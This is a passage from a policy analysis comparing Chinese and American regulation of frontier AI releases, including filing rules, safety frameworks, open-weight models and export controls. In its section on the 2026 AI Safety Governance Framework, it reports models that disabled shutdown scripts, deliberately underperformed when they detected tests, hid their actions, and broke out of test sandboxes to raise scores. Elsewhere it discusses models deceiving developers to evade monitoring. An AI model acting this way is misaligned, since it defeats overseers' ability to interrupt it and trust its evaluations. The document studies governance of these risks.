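Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and let it write code on the laboratory's own servers for months before any of these duties begin. The duties also do not apply to a service sold only to customers abroad.

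The rules are less clear for published weights. The standard defines a provider as an organisation or individual offering services through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", and downloadable weights do not obviously fit that definition. A company that uploaded its weights to a foreign website and ran no chatbot in China would have a good argument that it had nothing to file. Officials could answer that "etc." is broad enough to include published weights. Most leading Chinese developers run public chatbots, so they have to file anyway, but the filing is for the service. Neither the Measures nor the standard expressly requires them to wait for approval before uploading the weights.

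The law requires officials to examine a chatbot before launch, even though they could still shut it down afterward, but gives them no clear occasion to examine an open-weight release. This is a serious gap in the argument from regime security.

### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials write about AI escaping control mainly in a separate document with less legal force, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, has published three editions of it under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

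TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. According to The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. It was then one distant possibility in a longer list.

The second edition, in September 2025, gave the idea more prominence. The drafters now described a sudden leap in intelligence that comes before the bid for resources and power, and they made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in a commentary on the CAC's website, called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The second edition also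 added a five-level method for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. They read the document as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers think, though these are not always the people who decide.

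A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited reports that models had altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others had detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some had broken out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. It also warned that AI has begun to improve itself, and that progress could outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

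The claim about China concerns these problems, which the committee treats as current. The committee also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Yet the same edition calls promoting innovation the "first priority", while making risk prevention its starting point and aim. Officials could cite that sentence to justify either holding back a model or releasing it.

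The Framework also leaves testing arrangements undecided. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. His remarks are useful evidence because he had no reason to make the system look weaker than it is. In the same report, a researcher at a state institute described the intended testing system, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

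Nobody has to follow any of the three editions. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new edition is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise AI products. The February 2024 technical document on content also began as guidance and became a national standard a little over a year later. If the Framework also becomes a standard, Chinese developers may one day have to show that their models do not deceive testers, which they do not have to do now.

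### Agents and the missing AI law

The CAC and other agencies came closer to regulating conduct in May 2026, when they issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and algorithm manipulation, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

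An agent that met all of these aims would be much safer than one that met none. But developers are left to decide how quickly they must be able to stop an agent and how to prove that they can. Chinese law allows only statutes, regulations and formal ministerial rules to create administrative penalties, so guidelines, recommended standards and the Framework have to rely on penalties set elsewhere.

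A comprehensive AI law could have set the duties and the penalties. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Lawmakers instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026. The article commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not specify what a developer must do before a launch. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into a comprehensive law.

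### Federal review in the United States

The US federal government came closest to imposing a general duty in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order allowed officials to demand information but not to forbid a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

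In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements, which survived the change of president, let government scientists run their own evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which no Chinese developer has to allow under the filing procedure. But no law requires a company to sign such an agreement.

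The standing federal review is now based on Trump's order of 2 June 2026. Early access under the order is voluntary, so a developer that refused to provide it would break no law. But a developer might be afraid to refuse, since security agencies have many ways to harm a company that needs federal contracts and export approvals.

The administration kept its August testing framework secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the testers look for deception and attempts to evade oversight, or only for help with cyberattacks and weapons. They also could not tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay. China publishes the pass marks for its chatbots, including the number of questions, so on this point a Chinese developer knows better than an American one where it stands.

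### California and New York

California has gone further than Congress with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the recent laws that show policymakers paying more attention to loss of control.

The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

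The Act lists a model evading the control of its developer or user among the ways a catastrophe can arise. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, whereas China's filing procedure does not cover internal models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so an American company cannot avoid the Act by giving its model away.

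SB 53 also has large gaps. No official approves a model before launch, and the company chooses its own tests and thresholds. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample safety framework that marks which passages come from SB 53 and which from the European Union's code of practice. It classed its examples of assessment methods as additions that neither text directly supplied. The law's own threshold is based on computing operations rather than abilities, so a developer that gets the same performance from less computation can fall below it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. Employees may be a stronger check than the fine, because the law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

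New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. As a result, neither state's law prohibits releasing a model on the ground that it is too dangerous. From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

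### The duties side by side

| | What triggers a duty | What must be tested | Who checks | What is published | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China: Interim Measures and standard** | Offering a public service in mainland China that could shape opinion | Training data, answers and refusals, against 31 content risks | The company, then the provincial and national CAC | The list of accepted services; no test results | Refusal of the filing, warning, suspension, fines under other laws |
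| **China: Framework and agent guidelines** | No binding trigger | No fixed test; advice covers deception, shutdown and agents' conduct | The company; regulators may use them as a benchmark | The guidance itself | None of their own |
| **US federal: June 2026 order and CAISI agreements** | Selection by the NSA director, or an agreement with CAISI | Nothing by law; officials run their own tests | CAISI and security agencies | Little; the August framework is not public | None for refusing access |
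| **California: SB 53** | Training with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control, by the company's own methods | The company; the state receives reports | Safety framework and summaries of assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York: RAISE Act, from 2027** | Much as in California | Much as in California | The company; a new state office oversees | Safety framework and related disclosures | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

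Of these governments, only China has a published legal procedure that lets an official block a model before the public gets access. California's law is the only one already in force that requires a developer to address loss of control in writing. The two requirements hardly overlap. A model could pass the Chinese examination even if its developer knew nothing about its capacity to deceive. An American developer could release a model on the same day it published a full account of that capacity.

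### Whether a laboratory can comply without testing for danger

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, concluded in October 2026 that a Chinese laboratory can meet every rule without evaluating its models for dangerous capabilities. The texts largely support this conclusion. The Measures concern public services and their content, none of the standard's 31 risks requires measuring what a model can do, and the documents that discuss deception and escape are guidance.

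Two requirements may be exceptions. The test bank must include questions on terrorism, so a company will probably ask its chatbot how to make a bomb, but a refusal earns full marks, as it does for biological weapons. Services for critical infrastructure also need protection suited to the level of risk. The standard doesn't specify what protection to use, so a strict official could interpret this as requiring a test of whether the model can attack the system it works in.

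The best candidate is a rule from outside AI regulation. Under ethics review measures that China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023, a research organisation needs an ethics committee's approval, followed by a second review by outside experts, for certain projects. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health. The rule applies during development, before any public service exists, and a committee could insist on a dangerous-capability evaluation but does not have to. Committees mostly judge research plans, and a general-purpose model may not appear to fall under the rule until a customer uses it in a risky setting.

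So the judgement is a sound reading of Chinese law, but it does not show that Chinese laboratories run no such tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that companies could be testing in private, and a company with no duty to publish has little reason to disclose a bad result.

The same is true of much of the United States. Federal law does not require a dangerous-capability evaluation either, and a small developer, or one whose model falls below California's threshold, can release whatever it likes. Even a large developer could satisfy SB 53 with a fairly thin set of tests if it described them honestly. The American advantage is that the developer would have to describe its tests, so rival companies, journalists and its own staff could see how thin they were.

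### Pressure outside the rules

People who know Chinese politics may find this attention to legal texts naive. A company that depends on the state for its licences, its computing power and its founder's freedom to travel will obey officials without the threat of a legal penalty. If an official asks what a new model can do, the company will find out. On this view, the absence of a rule about dangerous capabilities proves little, because Beijing has never needed a rule to stop a company. Shih's account of shutdown teams at the big internet firms describes this kind of power. Both governments also act outside their ordinary review procedures, as Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic and Beijing's October 2026 export rules show.

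The reply is right about power but less convincing about knowledge, because a written duty to test is one of the main ways officials learn of a danger. Without a test, there may be no result to report, however much the company fears the person asking.

Informal pressure can also speed up a release. A Chinese ministry that wants a domestic model to beat an American one can call a laboratory to urge a faster release, and a laboratory that wants another month of testing has no statute to cite. American companies have little more to cite at the federal level, where the White House can praise a fast launch as easily as it can ask for a delay. In California, SB 53 gives a cautious engineer slightly more support, because the state can fine a company for not following its own published framework.

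## What Chinese developers release and disclose

Chinese law does not require developers to publish their safety tests, and they rarely do. In *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The figures in China Economic Review break down as follows:

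| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Something about safety, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing about safety | 813 | 94.9% |

A result counted only if it came from a safety evaluation and could be matched to a specific model. A company's promise to test its models carefully would not count. The figure of 13 releases in the third row was calculated by subtraction, and for these the company presumably published a promise of that kind.

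The total of 857 releases makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, and then again in versions for chat, coding or images. A company that released ten closely related versions and published thorough results only for the largest would have results for one release in ten. The total also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when American companies published less about safety too. But the size of the total doesn't affect the number of results published at launch, which was nine from nine companies together in almost six years.

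DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights, so their publication could not have affected the decision to release the model.

Nobody outside the companies can count the tests they ran but did not publish. Unpublished results could be enough for the argument from regime security, which requires officials, but not the public, to know about a danger. But the results that companies routinely send to officials in the CAC filing cover only what a chatbot writes.

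### The American record

Leading American developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Many of these cards cover deception and dangerous capabilities. Nobody seems to have counted American releases by SemiAnalysis's method, so there is no American percentage to compare with the Chinese 3.6 per cent.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026, in which seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Its grade was only a C+, according to *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reports that the index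 found the whole industry failing to deal with existential threats.

The two records measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted documents for every model over almost six years, while the index graded companies in one season on much more than testing. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work, for example, which has no bearing on whether the company tests its models before release. Companies also usually publish system cards for flagship models, so counting every minor American release would make American companies look less open than their reputation suggests.

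American developers have skipped or delayed some model cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier, and xAI released Grok 4 that July several weeks before publishing its card. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires some of the disclosures that put American developers ahead of Chinese ones.

Chinese developers are more open in one respect, the release of model weights. Anyone with enough hardware can test a model whose weights are public, while outsiders can study a closed model only through the access its developer allows. Outside testing can make up for some of the missing disclosure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own to measure whether models refuse harmful requests, even when users try common tricks, and still answer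 harmless ones. A developer does not have to publish anything for its models to be scored. But the index covers refusals and not conduct, and outsiders can usually test an open-weight model only after its release.

### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Three Chinese companies published the weights of unusually capable models in 2026, including DeepSeek, which released V4, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which released GLM-5.2. In early July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that such models were closing the gap with the frontier so quickly that policy analysts thought new regulation might be near.

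Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that within a day Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a program that users see), a first for a Chinese model.

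K3 was less impressive across a wider range of tasks. By scaling01's count, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that place K3 within one generation of the American frontier.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials who wanted to keep them private therefore had eleven days' public notice. During that time, the model was a leading news story and was on display at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi opened. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

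### Why Beijing allows open weights

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) sets out five possible explanations for why a state that wants control might let companies give away models it cannot recall, and notes that several could be true at once. The best-supported explanation begins with a shortage of chips.

A company that runs a closed service needs chips to answer every customer's request. If it publishes the weights, customers can use their own chips, and the company can keep more of its scarce supply for training the next model. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang also put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and under $40 billion for the equivalent firms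 in China.

Domestic chips cannot yet fill the gap. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, and that American controls on chipmaking equipment make Chinese chips more expensive to mass-produce. Published weights also help, because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to a leading model without needing its developer's permission. Programmers abroad also improve the models for free.

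Beijing also gains influence abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. He calls this approach "using technology to carry rules".

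American critics describe this less favorably. Sharma compares it to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications, in which the supplier profits from everything customers must buy to go with a cheap product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. The committee wants the United States to build competing open models, so it has reason to stress the strategy. But Zhang's article supports its view that at least some people in China welcome the dependence.

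Open weights can also free China from foreign suppliers. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, so they depended on Meta continuing to publish its models. A ministry or bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can suddenly lose access. If it has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it on classified data. This is a good reason for the state to hold the weights of Chinese models but a weaker reason to publish them, since a ministry could get a private copy from the developer.

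Chinese companies have their own reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said that his company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. He added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to release its models openly to enter that market. Some engineers also believe in openness. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants everyone to have cheap access to the most advanced AI because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Beijing may therefore have had to do little more than allow open releases.

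All these benefits give Beijing more to lose by stopping a release, but they depend on circumstances that could change. Chinese companies would gain less by giving their models away if they had plenty of chips, or if their customers could not easily leave.

### The models that stay closed

Chinese developers keep some of their models closed, including ByteDance's Doubao models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as online services. It resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, but asked other companies that host them for a share of the revenue.

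The known reasons for keeping these models closed are commercial. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, when engineers wanted to publish everything and managers wanted income from the online service. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can serve more customers itself than a start-up can, and it can sell them other products. Alibaba also returned to publishing its top Qwen models two versions later, which would be odd if officials had been worried about them.

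After release, officials can switch off only closed models, so China's most controllable models are controllable largely because of their developers' business strategy.

### Webster's inference

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Since it did not stop the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, he concludes that officials did not regard these releases as an unacceptable risk.

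Webster thinks the Chinese authorities are unlikely to clamp down on open models over the common prediction that these will help dissidents evade censorship and organise a revolt. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor what they write, so the authorities could probably trace any campaign, whether or not AI helped to produce it. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers also train the models to observe some political limits before releasing them. Discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party even without AI.

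Users can remove the political training. The American company Perplexity did so in early 2025 and published an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1. Chinese developers kept publishing weights afterward, which supports Webster's view that officials feel secure about the domestic internet.

Webster considers cyberattacks and new biological or chemical weapons more likely to cause a clampdown, and any government would want to prevent those. If he is right, the argument from regime security, that the Party will be stricter than a democracy because it fears for its own rule, is weaker for the risks that matter most.

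Even these might not lead to a ban. China's computer systems were already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, so a better hacking model changes an existing problem. An attacker also needs skill, money and a reason to attack China. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that only the United States has enough computing power to use such models on a threatening scale, and that it already has better ones. For biological risks, officials could order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and still let them publish their models.

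Webster's conclusion follows only if officials considered the models' risks, which the law does not clearly require before a company publishes weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged the risk acceptable or never asked about it. Given the publicity around K3, it is hard to believe that officials ignored that model completely. By early July the Ministry of Commerce had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits on their most advanced models. But officials could have weighed the loss of valuable technology, or the risk of cyberattacks, without considering whether a model might evade its users' control.

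His argument is also about what officials tolerated, which is weaker evidence than what they wanted. Webster thinks Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference left the balance between openness and security undecided. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* says Xi's term "open source" is vague enough to let officials take open models "off the table if required".

### How far Chinese models trail

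The main rival explanation is that officials may have allowed K3 because Chinese models trail American ones and it was not dangerous enough to stop. They might still act against a stronger model.

The size of the gap determines how long that explanation can last. In August 2026, Webster reported a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American ones. By 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, based on general benchmark scores. The gap is wider for cyberattacks, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's October analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

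The gap could grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation of American models.

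Liang's estimate of two years is much larger, but it refers to the shortage of computing power. Laboratories can partly make up for having fewer chips with better methods and distillation, so their models need not be two years behind. But comparisons of public models leave out the strongest American systems. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials in Washington had to think about that model well before those in Beijing had a Chinese equivalent to worry about.

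Mythos's ability to cause havoc online led to Washington's de facto licensing system, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the Party will "similarly panic" when a Chinese laboratory matches it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June that a Chinese laboratory would do so before the end of 2026. If a Chinese company then published the model's weights and officials did nothing, it would be much harder to argue that they had only been waiting for a dangerous model before stepping in.

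Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. After Beijing proposed new export controls in October, the Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off open models but was not doing so.

Several Chinese experts pointed out to Webster that being behind has an advantage. If advanced AI turns out to behave dangerously, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing can then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. This is a sensible plan for a danger that depends mainly on capability, such as skill at hacking.

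The plan is less reliable for unaligned models. Whether a model hides its aims can depend on how its developer trained it, and an American model may behave well because of safety work that a Chinese laboratory did not do. The Chinese model could then be the first to show the problem, after its weights are already public. The plan also relies on American companies disclosing what went wrong and on somebody in Beijing having months to act on it, and Raschka's figure of three months would not leave much time.

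### How much an allowed release should change the estimate

A simple calculation shows how much these releases count against the claim that Beijing would stop a model it saw as a threat. Suppose someone initially gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a company then publishes a powerful model without interference.

If there was a 10 per cent chance that officials saw this model as a threat, its release should lower belief in the claim only from 50 to 47 per cent. In 200 such situations, the claim would be true in 100, and Beijing would stop any model it saw as a threat. It would therefore stop the release in 10 of those situations and allow it in 90. In the other 100, the claim would be false and Beijing would let everything through. The release would go ahead in 190 situations in total, and the claim would be true in 90 of them, or 47 per cent.

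If the chance that officials saw a threat was 70 per cent, they would allow the release in only 30 of the first 100 situations. The claim would then be true in 30 of 130, or 23 per cent. In general, if q is the chance that officials saw a threat, belief falls from one-half to

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

Three releases count for more than one, but by how much depends on whether officials judged each model afresh:

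| Chance that officials saw each model as a threat | Belief after one release | Belief after three independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 23% | 3% |

The last column overstates the evidence from V4, GLM-5.2 and K3. Much the same officials presumably dealt with all three models, and whatever reassured them about one probably reassured them about the others. If their judgements always matched, three releases would provide no more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that if the claim is false, Beijing never stops a release. If Beijing would still stop half of the models it saw as threats, and there was a 70 per cent chance that officials saw a threat, one release would lower belief in the claim to 32 per cent, not 23.

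People who accept the rival explanation would choose a low figure, near the top of the table, because they think the models were too weak to frighten anyone. Someone as surprised as Ball would choose a higher one. The July meetings at the Ministry of Commerce are a reason to go above 10 per cent, though not far above it if the officials were mainly worried about losing technology. The same arithmetic applies to releases that Washington allows. American officials who test a model before its launch have a better chance of seeing a threat, so their decision to allow the release is stronger evidence of what they will tolerate.

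A low figure is consistent with the claim, but it could mean either that officials examined K3 and correctly found little to fear, or that K3 had dangerous tendencies that they had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing. In the second case, even a government certain to stop every threat it noticed would let nine out of ten such models through.

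## Cases in which a release was stopped or held back

Officials in Beijing allowed the release of Kimi K3, but governments and companies in both countries have stopped or delayed other models. Their reasons matter more than the number of cases, because testing the claim that state control deters the release of unaligned AI requires cases in which somebody stopped a model for what it did by itself, not for what it wrote or who might use it.

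### Chatbots withdrawn for what they wrote

In the summer of 2017, Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service QQ. One of them, BabyQ, had answered "No" when users asked whether it loved the Communist Party. The other, Microsoft's XiaoBing, had told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. Tencent said that outside companies supplied the chatbots and that it was adjusting the services. That August, Reuters reporters tried BabyQ on its developer's website and found that it now changed the subject when asked about the Party.

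ChatYuan, one of the first Chinese chatbots to follow ChatGPT, went offline in February 2023, soon after its launch, and a notice to users cited violations of laws and regulations. Users had already shared screenshots in which the chatbot called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and took a gloomy view of China's economy.

It is unclear whether an official ordered either withdrawal. A company that expects punishment may withdraw a chatbot without being ordered to, and people who believe the Chinese state deters such releases would count that as evidence for their view. But both chatbots reached the public before anyone stopped them, and anyone could see the offending replies in screenshots. A company afraid of punishment would have much less evidence to act on if a model concealed its aims.

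American companies have also withdrawn chatbots over speech, though they face no state censor. In March 2016, Microsoft was embarrassed when users got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages on Twitter, and it took Tay offline within a day of launch.

### The Ministry of Commerce's talks with developers

By 2026, Chinese officials were paying attention to the best models' capabilities as well as their output. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times in early July, described meetings over the previous month between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also sent officials.

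Three people familiar with the talks said the subject was foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said officials discussed limits on both closed and more open models, though the limits might apply only to future models. One said officials also considered placing new restrictions on who could invest in AI start-ups and making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology.

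The talks did not stop any releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month, while the ministry was still consulting companies about controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want a similar model of its own, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has publicly called for one.

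Beijing had already shown that it would pursue a company abroad to keep AI technology in Chinese hands. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) recounts that the state planner ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026 and that Manus declared itself independent again in August. The reversal cost the company's owners heavily, but officials had objected to the buyer rather than the agent, which stayed on the market throughout.

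### Proposals for tiered release

Chinese legal scholars want a more orderly system, in which the state would sort models by sensitivity and treat each level differently. Cheung and Wang describe a roundtable in May 2026 at the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University raised the problem that nobody can recall published weights. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

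| Level | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic, general-purpose open-source technology | A filing with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier open-source technology | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology that affects national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

Another scholar, Huang Li, would add a list of forbidden releases. Developers could not publish a model whose weights would help somebody make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

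These proposals would give officials a clear occasion to examine weights before a company uploads them, which the filing procedure does not. An assessor at Chen's second level could check whether a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off, but neither proposal requires this, because Huang's criteria concern misuse and Chen's levels depend on a technology's importance to the country. An unaligned model of little national importance would stay at Chen's lowest level, where a filing is enough.

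By late July, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to ordinary readers, which suggests some official sympathy. But Cheung and Wang found in August that only scholars and state media were discussing it, with no legislation behind it.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (Announcement No. 48, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Exporters need a licence for a restricted technology and cannot export a banned one.

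The main AI entries combine tests of data, size, skill and use:

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Large model | Trained on "important data", whatever its size | Restriction |
| Large model | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Restriction |
| AI agent | High performance in planning, teamwork or the use of tools | Restriction |
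| AI agent | High performance, and mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | None stated in the official summary | Ban |
| AI that helps find software weaknesses | None stated in the official summary | Restriction |

According to 荣, an agent can meet the threshold by breaking a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the steps. It can also qualify by choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90 per cent of the time. A third way is for at least 60 agents to work together at once, agree at least 85 per cent of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent.

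The criteria for requiring export permission in China would all measure competence. An agent that plans badly and deletes the wrong files is less likely to meet them than one that works well. Under the top-ten test, a model could drop out of the restricted group because rivals had overtaken it, without becoming any safer. The threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, whereas in China they would have to ask permission to export.

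### What the ministries exempt

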